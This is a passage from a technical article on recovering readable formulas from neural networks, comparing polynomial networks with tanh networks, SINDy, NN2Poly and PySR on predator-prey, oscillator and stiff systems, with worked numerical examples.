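where there are at least two inputs and two hidden units. With two of each and one output, the right-hand side is 3. Squares fail, as the example above shows, but cubes work, and there is no second way to write x³ + y³ as a sum of two cubes. With two outputs the requirement drops to 2, since the second output usually combines the squares in a different proportion and this rules out the alternatives.

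For deeper networks the result is weaker. Usevich and colleagues prove that only finitely many essentially different sets of weights give the same function if every pair of successive layers satisfies such a condition by itself, with each pair treated as having only as many inputs as the narrowest layer before it. Squares are enough in every layer if the layers never get wider and the network has at least two outputs and at least two units in every hidden layer. With a single output, the last hidden layer needs cubes. If the layers can have any width, a power of 2d − 1 in a layer of d units is enough, but for 50 units this means the 99th power. Usevich and colleagues obtain similar conditions for networks with biases.

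Even when only finitely many sets of weights produce the same function, there may be more than one. Usevich and colleagues conjecture that the weights of deep networks are typically unique too, but they give an exception in which two networks both compute the pair (x² + y²)² and (x² − y²)². One has x and y in its first hidden layer, and the other has x + y and x − y.

For trained networks, size is probably the bigger obstacle. One unnecessary hidden unit allows infinitely many sets of weights, because a unit with an output weight of zero can have any input weights. Modellers seldom know how many units a problem needs, so they tend to choose too many. Fronk and colleagues fitted a cubic in one variable, which has four coefficients, with a network of 180 parameters, and found that much wider layers gave similar results. The theorems, which hold for almost all weights, are little help here because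 an oversized network that has learned a simple function is one of the exceptions.

The same issue affects statistical scores for comparing models. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty of ½k ln N, where k is the number of parameters and N the number of data points. For the cubic, with 200 data points, the penalty is about 11 if k counts coefficients and 477 if it counts the network's parameters, though the function is the same. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, explain that the usual formula assumes that different parameters always give different models, which is false for network weights. A corrected criterion replaces k/2 with the learning coefficient, which is hard to compute. They give an exact method for computing it in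 models with two parameters. In some small polynomial networks with repeated weights, the learning coefficient falls as layers are added. Expanding the network into a polynomial first and counting its coefficients avoids most of this difficulty.

### Is another tool needed?

Expanding a trained polynomial network into a formula takes only algebra, so Fronk and Petzold's description of their method as "direct symbolic regression without using additional tools such as SINDy" is correct for that step. Choosing which terms to keep still requires model selection. For the predator-prey data at degree three, the formula has twenty terms, four of which belong to the true equations, and Fronk and Petzold leave the decision to drop the others to "further analysis by the modeler". SINDy makes the same selection by repeatedly fitting and thresholding. The advantage of a polynomial network is that the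 modeller starts with a formula that equals the trained model and can calculate exactly how much each deletion changes it.

Sometimes even perfect data cannot settle which terms are real. Consider the system dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x, started at x = 1 and y = 0. It moves around the circle x² + y² = 1 forever. Everywhere on this circle x² + y² − 1 is zero, so the equation

dx/dt = −y + k(x² + y² − 1)

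fits the data perfectly for any k. Scholl, Bacho and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Recovery of Differential Equations*, prove the general rule: the data determine a polynomial differential equation uniquely if, and only if, no polynomial except zero vanishes on all the observed values. A second orbit with a different radius would rule out the equation above, although a similar one of degree four would still fit both orbits.

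The predator-prey data are better in this respect, because perfect measurements would determine the equations. The orbit satisfies x + y − 3 ln x − 1.5 ln y = 2, and the logarithms prevent any nonzero polynomial from vanishing along all of it. With imperfect measurements, a polynomial that is close to zero on the orbit can still make different equations fit about equally well. *Robust identifiability for symbolic recovery of differential equations* (2024) develops tests for noisy data, including thresholds for deciding when the noise is too great to tell whether an equation is unique.

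Preferring the shortest formula does not always help. Scholl and colleagues give the example of a single travelling wave that solves the Korteweg–De Vries equation, a wave model with two terms on its right-hand side. The same wave also solves a one-term equation that only describes a shape moving at constant speed. If the data came from the Korteweg–De Vries equation, a rule that favours short formulas would choose the wrong one.

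A test inside the training region also cannot detect every spurious term. Gao and colleagues note that any formula can be given an extra term that is tiny within the range of the data but huge outside it. They recommend reporting that range with the formula and having experts in the field check the formula before anyone uses it.

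## Why a tanh network does not yield such a formula

The routine for a polynomial network starts by running the network on symbols instead of numbers. If we do the same with a tanh network of two hidden units, the computer algebra program simply returns the nine-constant formula we already had,

c₁ tanh(a₁x + b₁y + d₁) + c₂ tanh(a₂x + b₂y + d₂) + e

and there the routine gets stuck, because there are no brackets to multiply out. An addition formula for tanh does exist, but it turns tanh(u + v) into (tanh u + tanh v)/(1 + tanh u tanh v), which has four tanh functions in place of one.

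There are hardly any like terms to collect either. Two units merge if they have the same input weights and bias, or exactly opposite ones, since tanh(−u) = −tanh(u). A unit whose input weights are all zero is a constant and merges with e. *Irreducible Shallow Tanh Neural Networks Are a Manifold* (Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues, 2026) proves that nothing else simplifies. After these mergers, the remaining tanh functions can't cancel each other or add up to a polynomial. A tanh network with one hidden layer therefore never equals a polynomial on any region, however small, unless the network is constant. Any polynomial we derive from a non-constant one is an approximation.

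The standard way to approximate tanh by a polynomial is to cut off its power series:

tanh u = u − u³/3 + 2u⁵/15 − 17u⁷/315 + …

The power series of tanh u around zero never ends, and it converges only for u between −π/2 and π/2, or about ±1.57. This is because tanh is infinite at the imaginary number iπ/2, and a power series around zero cannot converge further out than the nearest such point. At u = 1, the first four partial sums are 1, 0.667, 0.8 and 0.746, which approach the true value of 0.762. At u = 2, they are 2, −0.667, 3.6 and −3.308, while the true value is 0.964, and adding more terms increases the error.

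### One product in four tanh units

The predator-prey equations need the product xy, which a Hadamard product computes exactly. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, show that four units with almost any smooth activation function can approximate it. Their construction amounts to building the product from two squares, xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and getting each square from the curvature of the activation function:

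u² ≈ [tanh(b + hu) + tanh(b − hu) − 2 tanh(b)] / (h² tanh″(b))

Here b is a bias, h is a small number that scales down the input, and the second derivative tanh″(b) measures how strongly tanh bends at b. The bias cannot be zero because tanh does not bend there.

We set b = 0.5, where tanh″(b) is about −0.727, and h = 0.1. Subtracting one square from the other cancels the constants 2 tanh(b) and leaves four hidden units. The table shows what each unit adds to the output for two pairs of inputs.

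| Hidden unit | Output weight | x = 2, y = 1 | x = 20, y = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(0.5 + 0.1x + 0.1y) | −34.39 | −22.84 | −34.33 |
| tanh(0.5 − 0.1x − 0.1y) | −34.39 | −6.79 | 33.93 |
| tanh(0.5 + 0.1x − 0.1y) | 34.39 | 18.47 | 31.13 |
| tanh(0.5 − 0.1x + 0.1y) | 34.39 | 13.07 | −15.89 |
| Network output | | 1.91 | 14.84 |
| True product | | 2 | 200 |

The tanh network is about 4% off for 2 × 1. It is useless for 20 × 10, because every tanh levels off and the network's output can never exceed 31.8. It does poorly even within the range of the predator-prey data. When prey peak at 6.9, there are 1.5 predators, and the network gives their product as 6.7 instead of 10.4.

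No weight in the table belongs to xy. The coefficient of xy is 1, and each unit supplies a quarter of it, which we get by multiplying the unit's output weight, its two input weights and tanh″(0.5). The same weights also determine what the unit adds to x, x², x³y and every other term. The contributions to x and x² cancel across the four units, but those to x³y do not. If we expand the whole network as a power series, it begins

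xy − 0.00906x³y − 0.00906xy³ + …

and goes on forever. For 20 × 10, these three terms give −706, which is neither the true product nor the network's output. The point lies outside the region where the series converges, so further terms would not help.

We can delete a term from a written-out polynomial and know exactly what changes, but we can't delete xy from the tanh network by removing a weight. Removing the first unit raises the output for 2 × 1 from 1.91 to 24.75, because the four contributions are large numbers that nearly cancel.

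We can make the network accurate over a wider range by choosing a smaller h. With h = 0.01, it gives 191 for 20 × 10, but the output weights grow a hundredfold, to about 3,439. Lin and colleagues point out that gradient descent cannot reach arbitrarily large weights, although they expect a reasonably good approximation from moderate ones. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a similar construction with a guaranteed error bound. We first choose the range of inputs and the largest error we will accept, and these determine the weights. A tanh network can thus multiply as accurately as we like, but only for inputs within a range chosen beforehand.

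Products of more factors need more units. Lin and colleagues prove that a single hidden layer needs at least 2ⁿ units to multiply n variables to arbitrary accuracy, so ten variables need 1,024. Deeper networks can multiply two quantities at a time, using about four units for each multiplication. Nothing in training favors an arrangement as tidy as the one in the table. The tanh network that Fronk and Petzold trained on the predator-prey data has 150 hidden units, and any of them may contribute to xy.

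### Unique weights that are still unreadable

Another approach would be to read the weights themselves. For this to work, the function should at least determine the weights, and tanh networks do better in this respect than some polynomial networks. A network that squares its weighted sums can compute x² + y² from two quite different pairs of units. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that this cannot happen in an irreducible tanh network with one hidden layer and one output.

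In an irreducible network, no unit is redundant. Every unit has at least one nonzero input weight and one nonzero output weight, and no two units have the same input weights and bias up to a change of sign. Two irreducible networks that compute the same function have the same number of units and the same weights, apart from the order of the units and the signs. Bioli and colleagues give an elementary proof that also covers networks with several outputs, and the two networks need only agree on a small region.

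The four-unit multiplication network is irreducible, so the only irreducible tanh networks that compute the same function are those we get by reordering its units and flipping their signs. There are 24 orders and two sign choices for each of the four units, which makes 384 sets of weights. This uniqueness rules out a second, conflicting account of the hidden units, but it does not make the one we have meaningful. All 384 sets contain the numbers in the table, up to sign, and a reader can't see from any of them that the network multiplies x by y.

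It also applies only to networks that compute exactly the same function. Reducing h from 0.1 to 0.05 changes the multiplication network's result for 2 × 1 only from 1.91 to 1.98, but raises its output weights from about 34 to about 138. As h shrinks towards zero, the function approaches xy and the output weights grow without limit. Bioli and colleagues prove that weights stay bounded if the functions approach an irreducible tanh network with the same number of units. Unlimited growth is possible here because no tanh network equals xy. By contrast, if polynomials of a fixed degree approach some function on a region, their coefficients also converge.

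Trained networks also often have redundant units, and the theorem does not apply to such networks as they stand. A researcher who wants a readable formula from a tanh network therefore usually uses a post hoc method instead of trying to read the formula from the weights.

### SINDy on a trained network

SINDy matches rates of change with terms from its list. These rates normally come from differences between successive measurements, so errors in the data affect them directly. A trained neural ODE gives a rate for any state, and SINDy can use those rates instead. The resulting formula contains errors from both the network and the regression, and it cannot contain a term missing from the list.

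A blog post, Stochastic Lifestyle's *Scientific Machine Learning*, describes a version of this for a modeller who already knows part of the predator-prey equations:

dx/dt = αx − U₁(x, y)

dy/dt = −δy + U₂(x, y)

The modeller knows that prey breed and predators die off, but not what happens when they meet, so two neural networks, U₁ and U₂, represent the unknown terms. After training, a plot of their outputs suggests a quadratic term, which SINDy can then identify more rigorously. If U₁ were the four-unit network above, fitting a multiple of xy to its output by least squares, over populations between 0 and 2, would give about 0.96xy. This is a good approximation, but it doesn't exactly match either the network or the true equation.

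Fronk and Petzold credit *Structure-preserving Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Data-driven Modeling* (Lee, Trask and Stinis, 2021) with recovering equations from conventional neural ODEs in this way, but the paper's main method has no tanh network to explain. It replaces the network inside the neural ODE with a weighted sum of candidate terms and trains the coefficients through the solver. A penalty favours small coefficients, and after each training step the method sets those below a millionth in size to zero.

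The result is interpretable by construction, like a polynomial network, except that every coefficient has its own weight. On the Lorenz system, a chaotic three-variable model, the first equation came out as −10.000108x + 9.999878y, and the true one is −10x + 10y. For a pendulum, the candidate terms included sines and cosines, and the method found −5.891 sin(q) − 0.107q where the true equation has −6 sin(q). The two terms are easy to confuse because sin(q) is close to q for small angles. When the model was built to conserve energy, the coefficient came out as 5.9998. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that, as in SINDy, the right terms must be on the list of candidates.

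### Expanding each unit as a power series

Another method uses the network's weights and needs no data. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) replaces the tanh in each first-layer unit with the first few terms of its power series. Each unit is then a polynomial in the inputs, and so is any weighted sum of the units. The method substitutes these sums into the series for the second layer, multiplies out, and repeats this for each later layer up to the output. *nn2poly* (2024) describes a software package for this method.

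We can apply the method by hand to the four-unit network, whose own coefficient for xy is 1. Cutting the series after u³ gives 1.38xy, cutting it after u⁵ gives 0.92xy plus terms of degree four, and cutting it after u⁷ gives 1.01xy plus terms of degree four and six. The first result is so far off because the method expands tanh around zero, whereas the inputs to this network's units are around 0.5.

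In general, the error depends on how far the weighted sums are from zero, and once that distance exceeds π/2, adding more terms doesn't help. Morala and colleagues therefore constrain the network during training. They scale the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 and require the absolute values of each hidden unit's weights, including the bias, to add up to one. Every weighted sum in the hidden layers then stays between −1 and 1. This makes NN2Poly only partly a post hoc method, since it works reliably on networks trained with this constraint.

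Morala and colleagues trained two tanh networks, one with the constraint and one without, on data from 4x₁ − 3x₂x₃ with a little noise. Each had three hidden layers of 100 units. The polynomial matched the constrained network closely but did not match the unconstrained one. Across ten constrained networks, the two terms with the largest average coefficients were the two in the true formula. The constraint also slowed training.

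The other difficulty is the number of terms. The degree multiplies from layer to layer, so series cut at degree three give a polynomial of degree 81 after four hidden layers. Morala and colleagues discard everything above a chosen degree, usually two or three, on the grounds that the higher coefficients tend to be close to zero. They also tested the method on a network that predicts which of seven types of forest grows on a patch of land from 54 inputs, such as elevation:

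| Highest degree kept | Terms per forest type | Agreement with the network's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 99.3% |
| 2 | 1,540 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 29,260 | 95.3% |

The third-degree polynomial is the worst of the three. Morala and colleagues explain that a longer series may be accurate over a wider range, but its error grows faster outside that range. More surprisingly, a linear formula matches a network of 300 hidden units on 99.3% of cases. This suggests that the constrained network was close to linear on these data, so the high agreement may be weak evidence about networks that rely more on the nonlinearity of tanh.

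The formula was still useful. In the polynomial for aspen, elevation had a negative coefficient, which contradicts what ecologists know about where aspen grows. The network, in fact, never predicted aspen. A reader could find this problem from the coefficients, although a table of predictions also shows it.

### Searching for a formula that imitates the network

Symbolic regression works without a list of complete terms or access to the weights. PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program, builds expressions from operations the user allows, such as addition, multiplication and sine. It changes and recombines these expressions at random, simplifies them, adjusts their constants, and keeps the most accurate one found at each level of complexity. To explain a network, the user gives PySR the network's inputs and outputs instead of measurements. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026)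 describes a software package that does this for any part of a network and can replace that part with the chosen formula.

*Distilling neural networks into equations to predict planetary instability* (2026) uses PySR to fit equations to 10,000 inputs and outputs of a network that predicts when planetary systems become unstable. Because the equations are fitted to the network instead of the original data, they approximate its predictions and help to explain them. The network also filters out variation that can't be predicted from the data, which may give PySR a better target. This approach produced equations that performed better than those fitted to the original data.

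Ioannou, Liò and Cicuta (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems*, found a similar benefit. They simulated a model of bacteria adapting to a change in nutrients, trained a neural ODE on a tenth of the data, and ran PySR on the data the neural ODE generated. PySR recovered two of the model's three equations. The right-hand side of the third is 2.079 − 3.78φ − λ − λψ, where φ and ψ are model variables and λ is computed from them and was also given to PySR as an input.

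| Data given to PySR | Formula found for the third equation |
|---|---|
| Simulation without noise | 2.076 − 3.77φ − λ − λψ |
| Simulation with 5% noise | 1.410 − λ |
| Neural ODE trained without noise | 2.024 − 3.54φ − λ − ψ |
| Neural ODE trained with 5% noise | 2.006 − 3.67φ − λ |

On noisy data, PySR found a clearly better formula from the network than from the raw data. The formula from the raw data omits φ, and its 1.410 is just the average of λ. But the formula from the network also lacks a term, λψ. This term averages only 0.045, and Ioannou and colleagues note that PySR compensated for its absence by lowering the constant from 2.079 to 2.006. The formula fits well, but its constant would mislead anyone who tried to interpret it.

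The search can be slow. In *Learning Interpretable Network Dynamics via Universal Neural Symbolic Regression*, Hu, Cui and Yang (2024) study systems of many connected parts, such as epidemics spreading between regions. They train one neural network to model how each part changes by itself and another to model how its neighbours affect it. A third model, pretrained on hundreds of millions of equations, then converts the inputs and outputs of these networks into formulas. This took about 4.5 minutes on average, compared with about 10 for PySR.

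A search can also return a formula that is hard to read. *Decomposable Neural Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports tests in which PySR found e^(1.2x₃) + sin(x₀ + x₁x₂) for one problem and, for another, an expression with about a dozen nested hyperbolic functions. The second is harder to read than a small tanh network. Even formulas built from familiar operations can be hard to understand. *SMILE* proves that a network of sines, products, logarithms and exponentials can reproduce any network of sigmoid units, which are tanh units up to shifting and scaling. A tanh network can therefore be rewritten using only textbook functions without becoming any easier to understand.

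Some users limit the search to avoid this. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026), which compares formulas with neural networks for collisions between atomic nuclei, allows only ratios of polynomials and restricts their powers. It also warns that several expressions can fit the same inputs and outputs about equally well. Two researchers starting from the same tanh network may therefore publish different formulas, even before any pruning.

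### When an approximate formula is good enough

A scientist who wants to know how predators and prey interact may use the network only to find a formula that predicts new data well, and may not care whether the formula matches the network. Tan and colleagues take this view of physics in general. They consider F = ma deliberately inexact, since adding terms for drag or relativity would make it harder to understand for little gain in accuracy.

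Tan and colleagues also report a case in which the formula is better than the network. They trained a network on a single path of the Lorenz system, hidden in data with many more dimensions, then used PySR to find a formula to replace the part that had learned the dynamics. The original network was the most accurate on the training path, but the formula had a much lower average error over 200 paths with new starting points. They suggest that the network had fitted details of the one path it had seen. The four-unit multiplication network behaves much the same way. For 20 × 10, the fitted formula 0.96xy gives 192, which is far closer to the correct answer of 200 than the network's 14.84.

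This is a strong argument for post hoc formulas in scientific discovery, and PySR has the added advantage of not being limited to polynomials. However, the argument assumes that the network is discarded afterwards. If the tanh network remains in use, say to set a hunting quota, a reader who trusts 0.96xy will expect 192 where the model outputs 14.84. The fit on small populations does not reveal this difference, and the better the formula describes nature, the more readily a reader will believe that it also describes the network. SymTorch allows the formula to replace the network, but the formula is then a new model that needs its own tests. In the Lorenz experiment, the replacement introduced errors that further training of the remaining layers reduced.

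A pruned polynomial network is also only an approximation to the trained model, so exactness alone does not distinguish it from a formula fitted to a tanh network. But the modeller can write the pruning error as a polynomial with known coefficients. Before refitting, this polynomial is the sum of the deleted terms, so it is easy to see which inputs would make it large. After refitting, the error is still a polynomial with known coefficients. The error of a formula fitted to a tanh network is the formula minus the network's nested tanh functions. We can compute it at any point we test, but to find where it becomes large we would have to understand the network that the formula was supposed to explain.

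## Tests on systems whose equations are known

The true equation behind field data is unknown, so researchers test polynomial networks on data simulated from an equation they choose and check whether the network recovers it. Fronk and Petzold did this for one ordinary polynomial and three differential equations in the 2022 paper that introduced polynomial neural ODEs (published in *Chaos* in 2023). They also trained a tanh network on the same data each time.

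| Test | True equation | Noise-free data | Degree of network | Correct digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartic | 3x⁴ + 16x³ + 5x² | 20 points, x from −5.3 to 2.2 | 4 | 7 |
| Predator-prey | dx/dt = 1.5x − xy, dy/dt = −3y + xy | 200 points, time 0 to 10 | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 2, 3 |
| Damped oscillator | dx/dt = −0.1x³ − 2y³, dy/dt = 2x³ − 0.1y³ | 100 points, time 0 to 25 | 3, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | dx/dt = y, dy/dt = 5y − 5x²y − x | 200 points, time 0 to 25 | 3 | 7 |

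The last column gives the number of significant digits to which the coefficients of the true terms were correct.

The quartic is a simple curve-fitting problem. Fronk and Petzold trained a polynomial network and a tanh network with three hidden layers of 100 units, five times each, and kept the best run of each based on test error and the look of the fit. The polynomial network reliably reached the same formula. The tanh runs varied, and all oscillated between the data points. The tanh network failed completely just outside the data. Prediction is hard there because the curve has already climbed to 720 at x = 3, nearly three times the highest value in the training range.

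The tanh network did much better on the predator-prey data. When Fronk and Petzold ran the trained models on to time 40, both the tanh network and the degree-four polynomial network followed the true populations accurately. The difference appeared only in the vector fields. The tanh network's vector field was close to the true one inside the training region but wrong outside it, while the degree-two polynomial network's was right in both places.

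The forecast was an easy test because the predator and prey populations repeat the same cycle. The training data cover roughly three cycles and the forecast to time 40 adds several more, so it extends far beyond the data in time but never reaches a new combination of prey and predator numbers.

The forecast for the damped oscillator spirals into a region with almost no training points. The swings shrink from about 1 at the start to roughly 0.45 at time 25, where the data end, and to roughly 0.3 at time 70, where the test ends. The tanh network was accurate for about 15 time units and then went wrong. Fronk and Petzold suspect that its errors grew as the motion died down because it never learned the centre of the spiral properly. The degree-three polynomial network stayed accurate to the end of the test.

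Earlier researchers had made this system easier for neural ODEs by cubing the inputs first. Fronk and Petzold did not, because doing so requires knowing in advance that the equation is cubic. But a polynomial network of degree three has cubic terms by construction, so much of that knowledge was built into it and not into the tanh network.

The Van der Pol oscillator, which scientists have used to model nerve impulses and vocal cords, has a limit cycle, a closed loop that the system approaches from different starting points. The tanh network again predicted the training trajectory correctly, here up to time 80. When Fronk and Petzold started both networks from x = 4 and y = 4 instead, the degree-three polynomial network settled into the limit cycle, but the tanh network did not.

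### The advantage of the right degree

In all four tests, the polynomial network could represent the true equation exactly, and the tanh network could only approximate it. The tests therefore measure how much a correct assumption about the form of the equation helps. It evidently helps a lot, but a scientist with a new system may not know whether the assumption holds. (Fronk and Petzold also tried a system of sines and cosines, where it does not.)

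Even for a polynomial system, the modeller has to choose the degree, and choosing one that is too high reduces accuracy. In the predator-prey test, the number of correct digits fell from six to two when the degree rose from two to three. This loss matters outside the training region, although two digits are enough for many purposes. The next table shows the results of putting 100 prey and no predators into the unpruned formulas that Fronk and Petzold printed. The true growth rate at this point is 150.

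| Degree of network | Prey growth rate from the recovered formula |
|---|---|
| 2 | 150.003 |
| 3 | −415.5 |
| 4 | 131.3 |

The degree-two network, which has the same degree as the true equations, produced an accurate predator-prey vector field outside the training region. The degree-three formula contains a spurious −0.00062x³ term, so it predicts that the prey die off rapidly when they should be multiplying. With the spurious terms deleted, the formula gives 148, but the accurate extrapolation then depends on pruning as well as on the network.

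Counting correct digits misses this problem, because the count covers only the true terms. Fronk and Petzold also trained a degree-four network on the Van der Pol data. It got the true coefficients right to about one part in a million, but it added a −0.000058x⁴ term to an equation that should be dx/dt = y. At x = 100 and y = 0, the true rate is zero, but the recovered formula gives about −5,785.

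It is not clear why degree three did worse than degree four on the predator-prey data. Fronk and Petzold give one formula for each degree, so the difference may partly reflect how a particular training run went.

### Would ordinary regression do as well?

Least squares gives a polynomial's coefficients in one calculation if we have its values at enough points. The quartic has five coefficients, and any five of the 20 exact data points determine them. The test shows that gradient descent can find these coefficients through a network, but least squares would find them without one.

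Differential equations are harder because we usually measure the system's state, not its rate of change, so SINDy usually has to estimate the rates from differences between measurements. Fronk and Petzold argue that neural ODEs avoid this step by integrating the model, and therefore need less frequent observations.

To see the size of this effect, suppose prey grow without predators according to dx/dt = 1.5x, and we count them every half time unit. If we estimate each rate from the counts just before and after, we get a coefficient of 1.64. If we instead choose the coefficient so that one step of a standard fourth-order solver takes each count to the next, we get 1.502. With counts every 0.05 time units, close to the spacing in the predator-prey data, the first method gives 1.501, so the choice of method hardly matters. SINDy would probably have done well on these data too, but Fronk and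 Petzold compare their network only with tanh networks.

Noise makes rates estimated from differences between measurements much less reliable. In a later predator-prey test, the measurements are 0.1 time units apart and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. A rate estimated from two of them would typically be off by about 14, while the prey's true growth rate at the starting point is 0.5.

This is a good argument for integrating the model, but integration does not require a polynomial network. We can keep the solver and give every coefficient its own weight, as Lee, Trask and Stinis did with SINDy's list of candidate terms. The network adds factoring, which saved no parameters in these small problems. The table compares the networks from Fronk and colleagues' follow-up study on noisy data with full polynomials of the true degree.

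| System | Coefficients in the full polynomial | Parameters in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic in one variable | 4 | 180 |
| Predator-prey | 12 | 160 |
| Damped oscillator | 20 | 660 |
| Lorenz system | 30 | 231 |

For systems of this size, fitting the coefficients directly through a solver seems simpler. The argument for using the network depends on how it performs on larger systems, and these experiments provide little evidence about that.

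### Noisy data

The follow-up study starts with the cubic 1 + x + 2x² + 4x³. Fronk and colleagues computed it at 200 points between −1.25 and 1.25 and added random errors with a variance of 9 (a standard deviation of 3). The cubic only ranges from about −5 to 13 over this interval.

Nobody could recover the coefficients to seven digits from such data. The usual least-squares formula gives a standard error of about 0.7 for the coefficient of x, whose true value is 1. A 95% interval is almost 3 wide and will usually include zero, so even an ideal analysis could not reliably show that the x term exists. A single recovered formula would be misleading here, and the modeller needs a plausible range for each coefficient instead.

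Fronk and colleagues get these ranges using Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution that describes how plausible different weights are before we see any data. Their prior was extremely broad. Combining it with the data gives the posterior distribution, which describes how plausible the weights are afterwards. A neural network's posterior is too complicated to write down, so they compared three ways of approximating it.

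The Laplace approximation trains the network as usual, then puts a bell curve around the best weights. The curve is narrow in directions where the fit quickly gets worse and wide in the others. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a long random walk through possible weights, visiting each region in proportion to its plausibility. Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior.

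All of these give uncertainties for the weights, but the modeller wants uncertainties for the coefficients, which can be very different. Suppose a coefficient is the product of two weights, and the data determine that it is 6. The weights could be 2 and 3, or 1 and 6, or −2 and −3, so each weight is very uncertain although the coefficient is not. If we treated the weights as independent, we might combine the 2 from one pair with the 6 from another and get a coefficient of 12.

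Fronk and colleagues first tried to calculate the uncertainty of each polynomial coefficient with formulas for sums and products of independent normal variables. These formulas did not always work because the weights depend on each other. The researchers then drew many complete sets of weights from the posterior, expanded each set into a polynomial and recorded the coefficients. The spread of each coefficient's recorded values shows how uncertain it is.

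The same dependence between weights complicates the Laplace approximation. In an oversized network, the weights can change in some directions without changing the function, so no data can limit them in those directions. The matrix used to calculate the bell curve's width then has no inverse. Fronk and colleagues use the Moore-Penrose inverse instead, which in effect assigns zero uncertainty to these directions. This is wrong for the weights but should matter little for the coefficients, which hardly depend on those directions. They recommend the method only for networks with fewer than 50,000 parameters, the size at which the matrix has 2.5 billion entries.

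For the cubic, Bayesian regression on the four coefficients gives an exact answer to compare with, because it needs no network and no approximation. All the methods gave similar results. The Laplace approximation gave slightly wider ranges than regression, MCMC gave slightly narrower ones, and variational inference gave the narrowest. The Laplace approximation took one minute and MCMC took 30 minutes.

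Fronk and colleagues repeated the analysis on 100 new datasets and counted how often the 90% and 95% intervals contained the true coefficients. The Laplace approximation behaved most like ordinary regression. MCMC was the least consistent, which is surprising because a sufficiently long random walk should give the right posterior. The walk was probably too short for a posterior with so many equivalent sets of weights, although their diagnostic tests on one dataset did not reveal a problem. They use regression only to check the other methods, but if the best network method is the one closest to regression, regression is the better tool for this problem.

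### Noisy differential equations

In the noisy predator-prey test, Fronk and colleagues simulated the populations at 100 times between 0 and 10. They made ten copies of this trajectory and added errors with a standard deviation of 2 to each. These errors are large for a prey population that starts at 1, and about three in ten of its first measurements would be negative. The test also uses more data than most ecologists could collect, since few can run the same population ten times from the same start.

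A neural ODE needs a starting state for each short forecast during training, and measurements this noisy make bad starting states. Fronk and colleagues therefore smoothed the data with Gaussian process regression, which fits a smooth curve by assuming that values at different times are related in a specified way. For the predator-prey data, they assumed that the curve is periodic. This is true of the system, but a modeller would have to know or guess it. The smoothed curve could also supply rates of change for SINDy, so it would have been useful to test SINDy on the same smoothed data.

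Training used 89 overlapping stretches of 12 points each. Fronk and colleagues then ran the resulting models for five times as long as the training data:

- With the Laplace approximation, the predicted oscillations faded slightly and drifted a little out of step with the true ones.
- With variational inference, they also faded slightly, but the ranges for the coefficients were too narrow.
- With MCMC, which did worst, the oscillations died down over time.

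True predator-prey oscillations do not fade. Some of the fading in the prediction may come from averaging over many sampled models. If each model oscillates steadily but at a slightly different speed, their average still fades.

For a comparison without a neural network, Fronk and colleagues used approximate Bayesian computation. This method tries many parameter values and keeps those whose simulations resemble the data. It did worse than all the network methods, and some of its ranges were very wide and far from the true values. The result is encouraging for the network, but this comparison was easier than the one for the cubic. Fitting the twelve coefficients directly through the solver would have shown whether the network contributed anything.

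The damped oscillator was harder. The data were ten noisy copies of 500 points, with noise of standard deviation 0.6. By the end of the training period, the oscillations were smaller than the noise. MCMC could not predict the system beyond time 2, even after extensive tuning. Variational inference gave intervals too narrow to contain the true trajectory. The Laplace approximation was the most accurate.

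On the chaotic Lorenz system, none of the three methods was clearly best. The data were ten copies of 900 points with added noise of standard deviation 2, which is small compared with the system's swings. The 95% intervals of all three methods contained the true trajectory. This may be weaker evidence than it sounds, because small differences grow quickly in a chaotic system, and intervals can become wide enough to contain almost any trajectory.

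Modellers often know part of an equation. In a last test, Fronk and colleagues gave the network the predator-prey equations without the prey's breeding term, 1.5x, and without the xy term for the predators' growth from eating prey. The network recovered both terms, and most of the coefficients that should have been zero came out close to zero.

Fronk and colleagues recommend the Laplace approximation for problems like these, as the fastest and easiest of the three methods. A modeller can also use the ranges it gives for pruning, and consider dropping any term whose range includes zero. But with that much noise, this rule would usually delete the cubic's x term, which does belong in the equation.

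### Stiff systems

A system is stiff if some of its processes are much faster than others and the fast ones die out quickly. Chemical reactions are often stiff because their rates differ by many orders of magnitude. The 2022 tests left out stiff systems.

The difficulty comes from the solver. For example, the solution of dy/dt = −10,000y falls almost to zero within a thousandth of a time unit. The simplest explicit solver, forward Euler, computes the rate at the current point and follows it for a step of length h, which multiplies y by 1 − 10,000h. With h = 0.001 the multiplier is −9, so y changes sign and grows ninefold at every step instead of decaying. The solver needs tiny steps to avoid this, even long after the fast process has finished.

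In *Training Stiff Neural Ordinary Differential Equations with Implicit Single-Step Methods*, Fronk and Petzold (2024) show how much computation a stiff system can require, using a Van der Pol oscillator with a coefficient of 1,000 instead of 5. An explicit solver needed 422,442 time points and almost three million evaluations of the equations, while an implicit solver needed 857 points and 7,123 evaluations. Training a neural ODE requires thousands of such solutions. When Fronk and Petzold tried to train a polynomial network on this system with an explicit solver, using the spacing of the data as the step length, training became unstable and stopped. They add that a neural ODE can become stiff during training even if the system that produced the data is not.

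Implicit solvers remain stable because they use the rate at the end of the step, which they have to find by solving an equation. But a stable solver can still be inaccurate, which is why the network trained with backward Euler learned a coefficient of −32,815 instead of −10,000. Backward Euler divides y by 1 + kh if the coefficient is −k. With 50 data points, h is about 0.000204 and the true solution shrinks by a factor of 7.70 from one point to the next, so k has to be 32,815. More accurate solvers did better on the same data:

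| Solver | Coefficient from 50 points | Coefficient from 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| Backward Euler | −32,815 | −10,518 |
| Trapezoid | −7,546 | −9,992 |
| Radau3 | −9,251 | −9,999.9 |
| Radau5 | −10,043 | −10,000.0 |

In stiff systems with several variables, terms can also become hard to distinguish. One of the tests in the implicit-solver paper was

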